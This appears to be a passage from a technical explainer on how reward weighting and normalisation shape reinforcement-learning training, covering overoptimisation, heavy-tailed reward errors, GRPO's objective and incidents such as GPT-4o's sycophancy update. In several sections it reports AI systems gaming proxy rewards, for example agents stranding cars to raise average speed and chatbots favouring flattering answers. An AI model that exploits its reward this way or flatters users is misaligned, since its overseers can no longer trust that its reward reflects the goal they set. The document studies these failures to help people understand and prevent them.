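where the sum runs over all the other components and σ_T is the standard deviation of the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive this formula, with all weights equal to 1, for GRPO with very large groups of responses. GRPO's advantage is just a shifted and rescaled total, so it has the same correlations. They also show that if one standardises K uncorrelated rewards separately and then adds them, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the result, which is 0.71 for two rewards.

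The agent can still be pursuing the right goal when the correlation is low. In a plain policy gradient method, which only subtracts a baseline, the average update still improves the weighted sum, but noise makes small improvements slow to find. Suppose one action raises the first score by 1 more than another does, the two actions have the same average effect on the second score, and only the second score is random. Measuring that gain with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 200 samples of each action if the second score has a standard deviation of 5, but only 8 if it has a standard deviation of 1. Training may well stop before the agent has learned the first objective, and Ichihara and colleagues found that GRPO neglected the rewards that varied least.

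### Nominal and effective weights

Statisticians met the same problem in indices that combine several measurements into one score, such as university rankings. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights. If the three scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1, the squared correlation with the total is 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. By this measure, publications count 49 times as much as teaching.

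The squared correlation of an uncorrelated component is its share of the total's variance:

wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σ wⱼ²σⱼ².

Because the weights are squared, this share doesn't match the nominal weights even when all the standard deviations are equal. Weights of 2 and 1 give shares of 80% and 20%.

Even if the dean standardises the scores, correlations between them can still make some count more than others. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their squared correlations with the total are 0.657 each, while that of publications is 0.227. By this measure, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

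Paruolo and colleagues found such gaps in published indices, using a version of the squared correlation that also handles curved relationships. This statistic measures how much holding a component fixed would reduce the index's variance, on average.

- In a 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence.
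- In the 2009 Human Development Index, which compares countries, the weights ranged from 11% for school enrolment to 33% for income. All four components had about the same influence, because they were strongly correlated. In such cases, Paruolo and colleagues write, the weights are "little more than cosmetic".
- In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had the same weight. Holding one fixed would remove about two thirds of the variance, and holding the other fixed less than a tenth, because some of the components were negatively correlated.

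They then calculated which weights would give each component its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tried, some of those weights would have to be negative.

The psychometricians Stanley and Wang had introduced the term "effective weight" around 1970 for a related measure, the covariance between a weighted component and the total, divided by the total's variance. Effective weights always add up to 1, but Paruolo and colleagues object that they can't be interpreted as shares because they can be negative.

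All these measures describe how scores vary within a particular group, not which scores are most worth improving. If a university raises its score for teachers per student by 10 points, and that score has a weight of 20%, its total rises by 2 points, however little other universities differ on that score (as long as the scaling stays fixed). A university that wants to climb the ranking should compare this gain with its cost, as an exact optimiser would.

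The same ambiguity affects attempts to correct for correlation in training. Suppose two rewards have standard deviations of 1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.7. Their covariances with the total are 1.35 and 1.20, so by this measure they count almost equally. Olaleye and colleagues point out that whether this needs correcting depends on what the weights are meant to apply to. If the weights set the exchange rate between the rewards themselves, no correction is needed. A designer who doesn't want to count twice what the rewards have in common can first transform them into uncorrelated components and apply the weights to those.

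Olaleye and colleagues prove that, with two rewards and weights a > b, this correction gives the second reward a negative weight whenever the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.8. At a correlation of 0.9, the weights on the original rewards become about 1.33 and −0.25, so training pushes down a reward the designer wanted to increase.

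Giving an objective a larger nominal weight can also fail to improve it for reasons unrelated to spread or correlation. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raising the weight on correct syntax to 60% lowered the syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, as training collapsed into a narrow range of outputs.

### Compromises that no weights select

Sometimes no choice of weights selects the policy you want. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. One of the first two totals is always at least 0.5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. Normalising the scores can't help, because it has the same effect as changing the weights.

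The balanced policy, (0.45, 0.45), is on the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But it lies outside the *convex hull*, which Hayes and colleagues define as the set of policies that win for some choice of weights. A policy can win or tie for first place under some non-negative weights if and only if no random mixture of the available policies does better on every objective. Here, tossing a coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives averages of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives.

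One half of the rule follows because a mixture's weighted total is the average of its policies' totals. If a mixture does better than a given policy on every objective, its weighted total is higher, so at least one policy in the mixture must also have a higher total than the given policy. For the other half, we can plot the policies and their mixtures as points. If no mixture does better than a given policy on every objective, we can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) through that policy's point with no mixture on the better side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

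The robot's Careful policy wins for some weights only because its safety score is high enough. If that score were 0.98 instead of 0.995, Careful would beat Fast only at weight ratios above 30, but Slow would beat Careful at any ratio above 20, so Careful would never win. As the designer raised the weight on safety, the robot would switch directly from Fast to Slow at a ratio of about 23.

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tests weighted sums in a game where a submarine looks for treasure. Deeper treasures are worth more but take longer to reach, and ten trade-offs are Pareto optimal. The researchers trained agents with 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. An algorithm that keeps the objectives separate and learns many policies at once found nine of the ten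 trade-offs.

How much this matters depends on whether random policies are acceptable. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that the achievable values form a convex set, one without dents, only if policies may be random. In that case, according to *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same. Missing the balanced policy then doesn't matter, because a coin toss between the two extreme policies is better. But the weights still can't select the coin toss, which ties with both extremes at equal weights and scores lower than one of them at any other weights, so the designer has to choose the mixture directly.

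An agent can sometimes alternate between options instead of choosing between them at random. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White, the agent can earn a reward of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the third option gives a return of 10 on each objective, while alternating between the first two gives about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other.

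Neither solution suits every task. Roijers and colleagues note that tossing a coin to decide a patient's treatment may be inappropriate. They also describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the site with both because it partly satisfies two groups of clients. If that site lies outside the convex hull, no pair of prices can express this preference.

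A designer who wants such a compromise needs a rule other than a weighted sum. One option is the Chebyshev rule, which measures each policy's weighted shortfall from an ideal point on every objective, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 1 for each of the two extreme policies and 0.55 for the balanced policy, so the rule picks the balanced policy.

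Vamplew and colleagues explain that under the Chebyshev rule, returns no longer add up step by step, which standard algorithms for learning values rely on. If the ideal is (3, 3), an agent that earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) reaches it exactly, although each step on its own falls 3 short on one objective. In practice, the Chebyshev rule didn't reliably do better than the weighted sum. Shah and Jeewa found that it reached three of the ten trade-offs in the submarine game, one more than the weighted sum, but fewer solutions in a second game with three objectives.

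## What happens when rewards are distributed differently than the designer assumed?

A designer usually chooses weights before training, with some expectation of how the scores will vary. Suppose a chatbot's replies get one score for accuracy and another for friendliness. The designer adds the two with equal weight and expects each to have a standard deviation of 1. The actual scores can depart from this expectation in several ways:

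- The accuracy scores may be *narrower*. If their standard deviation is 0.2, most of the difference between two replies' totals comes from friendliness, so accuracy has a much smaller effective weight.
- They may be *saturated*, with nearly every reply at the top of the scale. The score then separates only a few failures from everything else. The chatbot can also trade accuracy for friendliness at no cost, as long as the accuracy score stays at the top.
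- They may be *shifted*. If every reply scores 2 points more than expected, the comparison between any two replies stays the same. But if the scale has a maximum, the shift can push many replies up against it and so saturate the score.
- The friendliness scores may be *heavier-tailed*, with a few replies far above the rest. A reply with a friendliness score of 50 beats almost any other, however inaccurate it is.
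- The friendliness scores may be *correlated with something unintended*, such as flattery. Training then increases flattery too, and gives up accuracy in exchange for it.

### How selection divides the gain

Training favours outputs with high scores, and so does *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. If the score has an intended and an unintended part, we can calculate how much of the gain in score comes from each.

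Write the score as S = X + Z, where X is the intended part and Z the unintended part. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, with means of zero and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The variance of S is σ₁² + σ₂², and the covariance of X with S is σ₁². Now define

k = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²).

The covariance of X − kS with S is σ₁² − k(σ₁² + σ₂²), which is zero. For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so X − kS has an average of zero whatever the score is. Therefore

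E[X | S = s] = ks.

If a program selects replies by their score alone, the intended part of the score supplies a fraction k of the expected gain, however strict the selection is. This fraction is a half when the intended and unintended parts have equal spread, and a tenth when the unintended part's spread is three times as large. The table shows the average result of keeping the highest-scoring of 16 replies when σ₁ = 1.

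| Unintended spread σ₂ | Gain in score | Gain in intended part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5.58 | 0.56 |

The score improves most in the last row, where the intended part improves least. A designer who sees only the score would think selection was working best in that case.

Training with a KL penalty splits the gain between X and Z in the same way. The optimal policy reweights replies by exp(S/β), which raises the mean of a normal variable by its variance divided by β. X therefore gains σ₁²/β and Z gains σ₂²/β.

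A designer may want two objectives, such as accuracy and friendliness, and give them equal weights. If friendliness turns out to have three times the standard deviation of accuracy, nine tenths of the gain in the total reward will come from friendliness.

### How true quality can fall

In this model, an unintended part only dilutes the gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that true quality should then keep rising with the score, though more slowly, but their experiments did not show this.

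Human judgements are expensive, so a large reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against the small models and measured its score on the large one. That "gold" score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

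R = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at zero at d = a/b, so the best point comes at a quarter of the KL divergence at which the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from tests with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

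*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model.

One explanation is that the unintended part isn't independent of quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature, and gives an example in which training makes acceptable replies rarer although the reward looked predictive beforehand. A similar example is easy to work out. Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of reply:

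- acceptable replies, 50% of the time, with a reward of 1
- plainly bad replies, 49% of the time, with a reward of 0
- bad but flattering replies, 1% of the time, with a reward of 3.

Across these replies, reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.85, so a designer who tested the reward on ordinary output would be pleased. But the best policy under a KL penalty depends heavily on β.

| | Acceptable | Bad but flattering |
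|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% |
| β = 1 | 66% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | 45% | 49% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 98% |

Doubling every reward acts like halving β, so a designer who doubled these rewards and left β at 1 would turn an improvement into a loss.

A difference in spread between good and bad outputs can have the same effect, even if all the scores follow bell curves. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have the higher average score, μ_c against μ_w, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w against σ_c. Choosing the better of two answers then helps. With enough answers to choose from, however, the highest score usually belongs to a wrong one. The turning point is roughly at

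n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²].

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, this is about 3,000 answers. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is only about 7, though this second figure is very rough because the formula is an approximation for large n. A designer who slightly misjudged the spread of wrong answers could be wrong about the safe number of samples by a factor of hundreds.

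In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested several language models and reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As they raised the number of samples from 1 to 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then declined, while the reward kept increasing. They also measured the distribution of rewards across 1,024 replies to each of 500 prompts, and found large differences between prompts. When many replies score close to the maximum reward, their analysis favours more cautious selection, because the reward model's errors can outweigh the small potential gain. A fixed amount of selection is therefore too much for some prompts and too little for others.

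### Heavy-tailed errors

Selection can fail completely if the errors in a reward have a heavy enough tail. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a as x grows. Power-law distributions, in which that probability might fall as 1/x³, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward U = V + X, where V is what the designer wants and X is the error. It proves that if V is light-tailed but the errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy that do no better than the reference policy on V.

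To see why, take a reference policy whose reward exceeds some high threshold t with a tiny probability q. Change the policy so that this happens with probability p = 10/t, and leave everything else in proportion. The average reward rises by at least about 10. The KL divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The first term is the important one, and its size depends on how fast q shrinks as t grows.

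| Threshold t | New probability p | KL if q = 1/t³ | KL if q = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in reward incurs almost no penalty if it comes from outputs that are rare and extreme enough. With the exponential tail, which counts as light, the penalty doesn't shrink as the outputs become more extreme. With a normal distribution, it would grow with t.

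A KL penalty is an average over the policy's outputs, so a huge change to 0.01% of them barely affects it. Raising the penalty's weight, β, doesn't help, because any β multiplied by a number close to zero is still close to zero. When the reward has a heavy tail, the normalising constant Z in the formula for the best policy is infinite, so no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the reference policy must have nearly the same average V as the reference policy. No part of the result requires the error to be independent of V.

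The outcome is better when X and V are both light-tailed, but they must also be independent. Then, if V has no upper limit, the average V of the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The same contrast appears when one selects outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, under slightly stronger assumptions about the tails. Raising the threshold keeps increasing the average quality of the selected outputs if the error is light-tailed, but if it is heavy-tailed, their average quality returns to that of unselected outputs, because a very high reward is almost always due to one huge error.

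These statements are about which policies exist, not which ones training finds. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise both the reward and the KL divergence, so V could still improve. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence to a fixed target, as some do.

They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. A model that takes texts of limited length can't have a truly heavy-tailed reward distribution, since there are finitely many such texts, but its scores could follow one over a wide range. The larger model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot, but were harder to classify on 30,000 strings of random tokens. They then searched for token strings with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of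 about 13 but gain only about 0.02 in reward. So they found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models, although a better search might have found more extreme rewards.

However, Gao and colleagues saw quality fall with reward models of the same general kind. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on quality, and show that even a little dependence can limit how much selection improves quality. Suppose quality, V, follows a standard normal distribution. The reward measures V exactly when it is below −1 or above 1, but adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 between those values. The error averages zero at every level of quality. But nearly all of the very highest rewards go to mediocre outputs with large positive noise, so strict selection can't raise average quality much above 1.

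Real reward models make systematic errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of replies, one good and one that exploited a known weakness. The models scored the good reply higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but several did worse than chance on particular weaknesses. In a category called "hedge stripping", one model scored the good reply higher in only 21% of pairs. Larger models weren't reliably better.

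Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, changed the tail of the reward distribution directly. They trained a small chatbot with GRPO on a reward model's scores, but first raised the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004. This changes the distances between the replies' scores but not their order. Under a KL penalty, the chatbot's score on a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed.

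Replacing the KL penalty with one based on *Rényi divergence*, which weighs large changes in probability more heavily, made the results much steadier. For the power-law column of the table above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 9, 12 and 16, so the penalty for rare, extreme outputs rises instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues created the heavy tails on purpose, because common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Their experiment therefore shows what a heavy tail would do but doesn't establish that deployed systems have one.

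A designer can also remove a heavy tail by clipping the reward, but this hides how large the rewards were. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program, whose profits depend on rare, huge gains and losses.

### Misweighted and mismatched rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of agents trained on slightly wrong rewards. The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine *proxy rewards* for these tasks, each standing in for a true reward that the agent never received.

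Four of the nine rewards were misweighted, meaning they had the right components but the wrong weights. For example, one traffic reward penalised acceleration too little. Others replaced a component with a related one, such as commuting time with average speed, or measured a component in only part of the road network.

The researchers then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks. This lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly as the agent switched to a different strategy. When agents were rewarded for average speed instead of commuting time, small networks learned to merge cars smoothly onto a motorway. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road and left them there, so those passengers never arrived. Traffic on the motorway then flowed faster, and because most cars were on the motorway, the average speed rose.

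Wrong weights alone did less damage. Pan and colleagues list only one of the four misweighted rewards as harmful, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes. This count may understate the harm. In Riverraid, a reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement helped at first but did harm with longer training. And when one of the researchers graded individual traffic policies for another part of the study, most of those trained on misweighted rewards counted as problematic. Still, it makes sense that misweighting did less damage, because neglecting a component still lowers a misweighted reward, whereas the average-speed reward did not penalise stranding a car.

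In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even when training on the proxy did harm. Building on this, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under an ordinary *base policy*, such as typical human driving. Optimising the proxy then takes the agent to situations the base policy rarely or never reaches, where the correlation may no longer hold. They reused three of the tasks, with the diabetes rewards swapped so that the agent saved money at the expense of health, and added a chatbot task. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

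| | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −0.9 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | – |

The penalty in the third column keeps the agent close to the situations and actions of the base policy, using a measure that, like Rényi divergence, penalises large changes in probability. It worked well in traffic and diabetes care, but recovered only about a tenth of the possible improvement in the COVID task, where the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists political cost with a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. Staying close to the base policy limits the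 harm from such an omission, but doesn't supply the missing objective. In the traffic task, the proxy and the true reward had the same nominal weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, and differed only in the first component.

Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best of several penalty strengths, but Liu and colleagues point out that choosing it requires the true reward, which a designer doesn't have. Liu and colleagues instead train the agent against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. Their method gave better worst-case results across five tasks and stayed competitive on the true reward, but it still requires an estimate of the correlation.

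Whether more capable agents exploit rewards more depends on the comparison. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the faulty reward itself. Gao and colleagues found that a larger chatbot gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at about the same KL divergence. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding models that write programs to pass a set of visible tests. Weak and strong models alike passed nearly all of these tests, but the stronger models did better on hidden tests of the same requirements. The stronger models therefore had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores, though even the strongest had some gap.

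### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the result.

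The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the effect. Results from the company's standard evaluations and from trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

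Adding a new reward signal can weaken an old one's influence even if the old one's weight stays the same. If the new signal has the same weight, is independent of the old one and has three times its standard deviation, the old signal's correlation with the total reward falls from 1 to 0.32. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether this is what happened, because the company doesn't disclose the weights, the scale or spread of any signal, how it combined or normalised them, or how much of the effect came from the ratings rather than the other changes. Its account is consistent with a new signal that had too large a weight, an unexpectedly large spread, or a modest spread but happened to reward agreement.

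### Goblins

In the second, better documented case, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

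OpenAI had trained the personality with a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language. But when the company compared outputs for the same task, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" received higher rewards than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The habit also spread beyond the personality. The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the style transferred during training, and that the company then reinforced it by using some of the model's outputs as examples for later training. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then and also had the habit.

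The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the bias but not its size. The size matters because, under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the optimal policy multiplies a word's odds by exp(u/β) if the word raises the reward by u and all else is equal. With β = 0.1, a reward increase of 0.01 raises the odds by about 11%, while an increase of 0.5 raises them 148-fold. OpenAI doesn't report the increase, the weight of the personality reward relative to the others, or whether it used a KL penalty, so it is unclear whether a large bias produced the goblins quickly or a tiny one built up over many rounds of training.

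## How does normalising a single reward change which prompts a language model learns from?

A trade-off can arise even with a single reward, because one network has to answer thousands of different prompts and a change that helps with some may make others worse. Each prompt's success rate is then like a separate objective, and the training algorithm sets their relative weights. *ReAPO* (Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO the most popular approach to training on checkable answers. In GRPO, these weights come from dividing by the standard deviation.

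### One group of answers

For an answer with reward r in a group of G, GRPO's advantage is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. If k of the G answers are right, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. For a group of eight:

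| Right answers | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that group. As *TRiMS* (2026) points out, the squared advantages in every other group add up to the group size G, here 8. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would add up to 2 in an evenly split group and 0.875 in a group with one right answer. The division therefore increases the influence of lopsided groups relative to even ones.

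### The objective behind the division

Davis and Recht (2025) work out how normalisation changes the goal of training in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* They consider algorithms that sample answers to a prompt, give each answer y a weight Z, and move the network's parameters by the average of Z × ∇ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability of the answer and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest.

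Write p for the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, the weight is just the reward. Since π∇ln π = ∇π, the average update is

Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = ∇p.

REINFORCE therefore maximises the average of p over the prompts, which is the model's average success rate.

In GRPO, with a very large group, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average update, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into

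∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

If an algorithm maximises some function h(p), its update is h′(p)∇p. So GRPO maximises the function whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and that function is 2 arcsin √p. To check this, note that the slope of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²) and the slope of √p is 1/(2√p), so the slope of 2 arcsin √p is

2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)).

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) also derives this objective and notes that it applies when the model trains only on answers it has just produced. Many programs, however, reuse each batch for several updates.

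Other weightings lead to other functions of p. In one form of rejection sampling, the model imitates only its right answers, each weighted by one divided by the number of right answers in the group. Davis and Recht show that this approximately maximises the average of ln p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds. The table gives the slope of each function, which is the weight on a small gain in p.

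| Algorithm | Function of p | Weight at 1% success | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| Division by variance | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

Under GRPO, one percentage point of success rate on a prompt the model almost never or almost always solves counts as much as about five points on a prompt it solves half the time. This can change which policy is best. Suppose a network has the capacity to achieve only one of two outcomes on a pair of prompts.

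| Success on the two prompts | Average p | Average 2 arcsin √p | Average ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0.30 | 1.16 | −1.20 |
| 2% and 60% | 0.31 | 1.03 | −2.21 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.70 | 1.98 | −0.36 |
| 98% and 40% | 0.69 | 2.11 | −0.47 |

GRPO's objective ranks success rates of 30% on both prompts above 2% and 60%, even though the average is one percentage point lower. It also ranks 98% and 40% above 70% on both, which again lowers the average by a point but makes the prompts less equal instead of more equal. Both rankings follow from the shape of the arcsine curve, which gets flatter up to p = 0.5 and steeper after that. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) conjectures that the extra weight on easy prompts helps to explain why models trained with GRPO lose variety in their answers.

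Davis and Recht point out that all of these functions increase with p, so a network that can answer every prompt correctly has the same best policy under each of them, which is to do so. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, and see no reason to prefer any function to p itself. But the choice matters if the network can't solve every prompt or if training stops before it does, as is usually the case.

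### How much the model learns from each prompt

The size of the update depends on ∇p as well as the weight, and ∇p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. A prompt with a weight of 10 can therefore move the model less than one with a smaller weight. In a simple model where one parameter sets the log-odds of success, ∇p equals p(1 − p), so GRPO's average update has size √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 for a prompt with 50% success and 0.1 for one with 1%, compared with 0.25 and 0.01 under REINFORCE. Both methods move the model most on prompts it solves half the time, but the update for the 50% prompt is 5 times as large as for the 1% prompt under GRPO and 25 times as large under REINFORCE.

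Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for any network and any group size, GRPO's update on a group exactly equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. If the algorithm skips dividing by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the variance instead.

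The larger steps on extreme prompts may be useful. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) shows that, for questions with a single right answer, the division adapts the step size to each prompt. A fixed step size that suits evenly split prompts makes slow progress on prompts where p changes little when the parameters change.

In practice the effect is smaller than the weights suggest, because groups are small. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), the standard deviation of a mixed group of up to 16 answers is at least 0.24. It can't exceed 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about two. Averaged over all the groups of eight that a prompt could produce, the weight is about 2.6 at 1% success and 1.9 at 50%, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 rather than 5 to 1.

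Small groups also often contain only correct answers or only wrong ones. All G answers in a group get the same reward with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the chance that an answer is correct. If a prompt has a 1% success rate, a group of eight answers is all wrong 92% of the time, and no choice of divisor helps with those groups.

Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of a language model that had tried each problem 64 times. With eight attempts per group, the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups. In the limit of very large groups, prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 24.7% of the total update under GRPO, compared with 13.9% without dividing by the standard deviation. In a simulation with groups of eight, these shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

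In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99, compared with 0.88 for training without dividing by the standard deviation. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so learning on one prompt could never reduce success on another. The standard deviation is also never above 0.5, so dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large at the same learning rate, which may explain part of the difference.

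The share of uninformative groups grows as a model improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that, for one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) named GRPO's uneven weighting the "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group's mean reward, so the objective is again the average success rate.

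Dr. GRPO also removes a second division, by the length of each answer. That division spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its words, so a long wrong answer is penalised less per word than a short one. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with both versions. Dr. GRPO stopped answers from growing ever longer and made wrong answers much shorter. Reasoning performance was maintained, so the main benefit was saving words. The experiment provides little evidence about difficulty weighting, because it removed both divisions at once and the length division offers a direct explanation for the result.

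### Dividing by the mean

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward:

A = (r − mean) / mean.

If a model samples eight answers to a prompt, each right answer might earn a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. One way to normalise these rewards is to subtract the group's mean and then divide by it. If only one answer is right, it gets an advantage of 7, but if seven are right, each gets only 0.14. Dividing by the mean therefore gives hard prompts more influence on training than easy ones.

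The objective is an approximation to the average of ln p, and it improves with the number of samples. It rests on the expansion

ln p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

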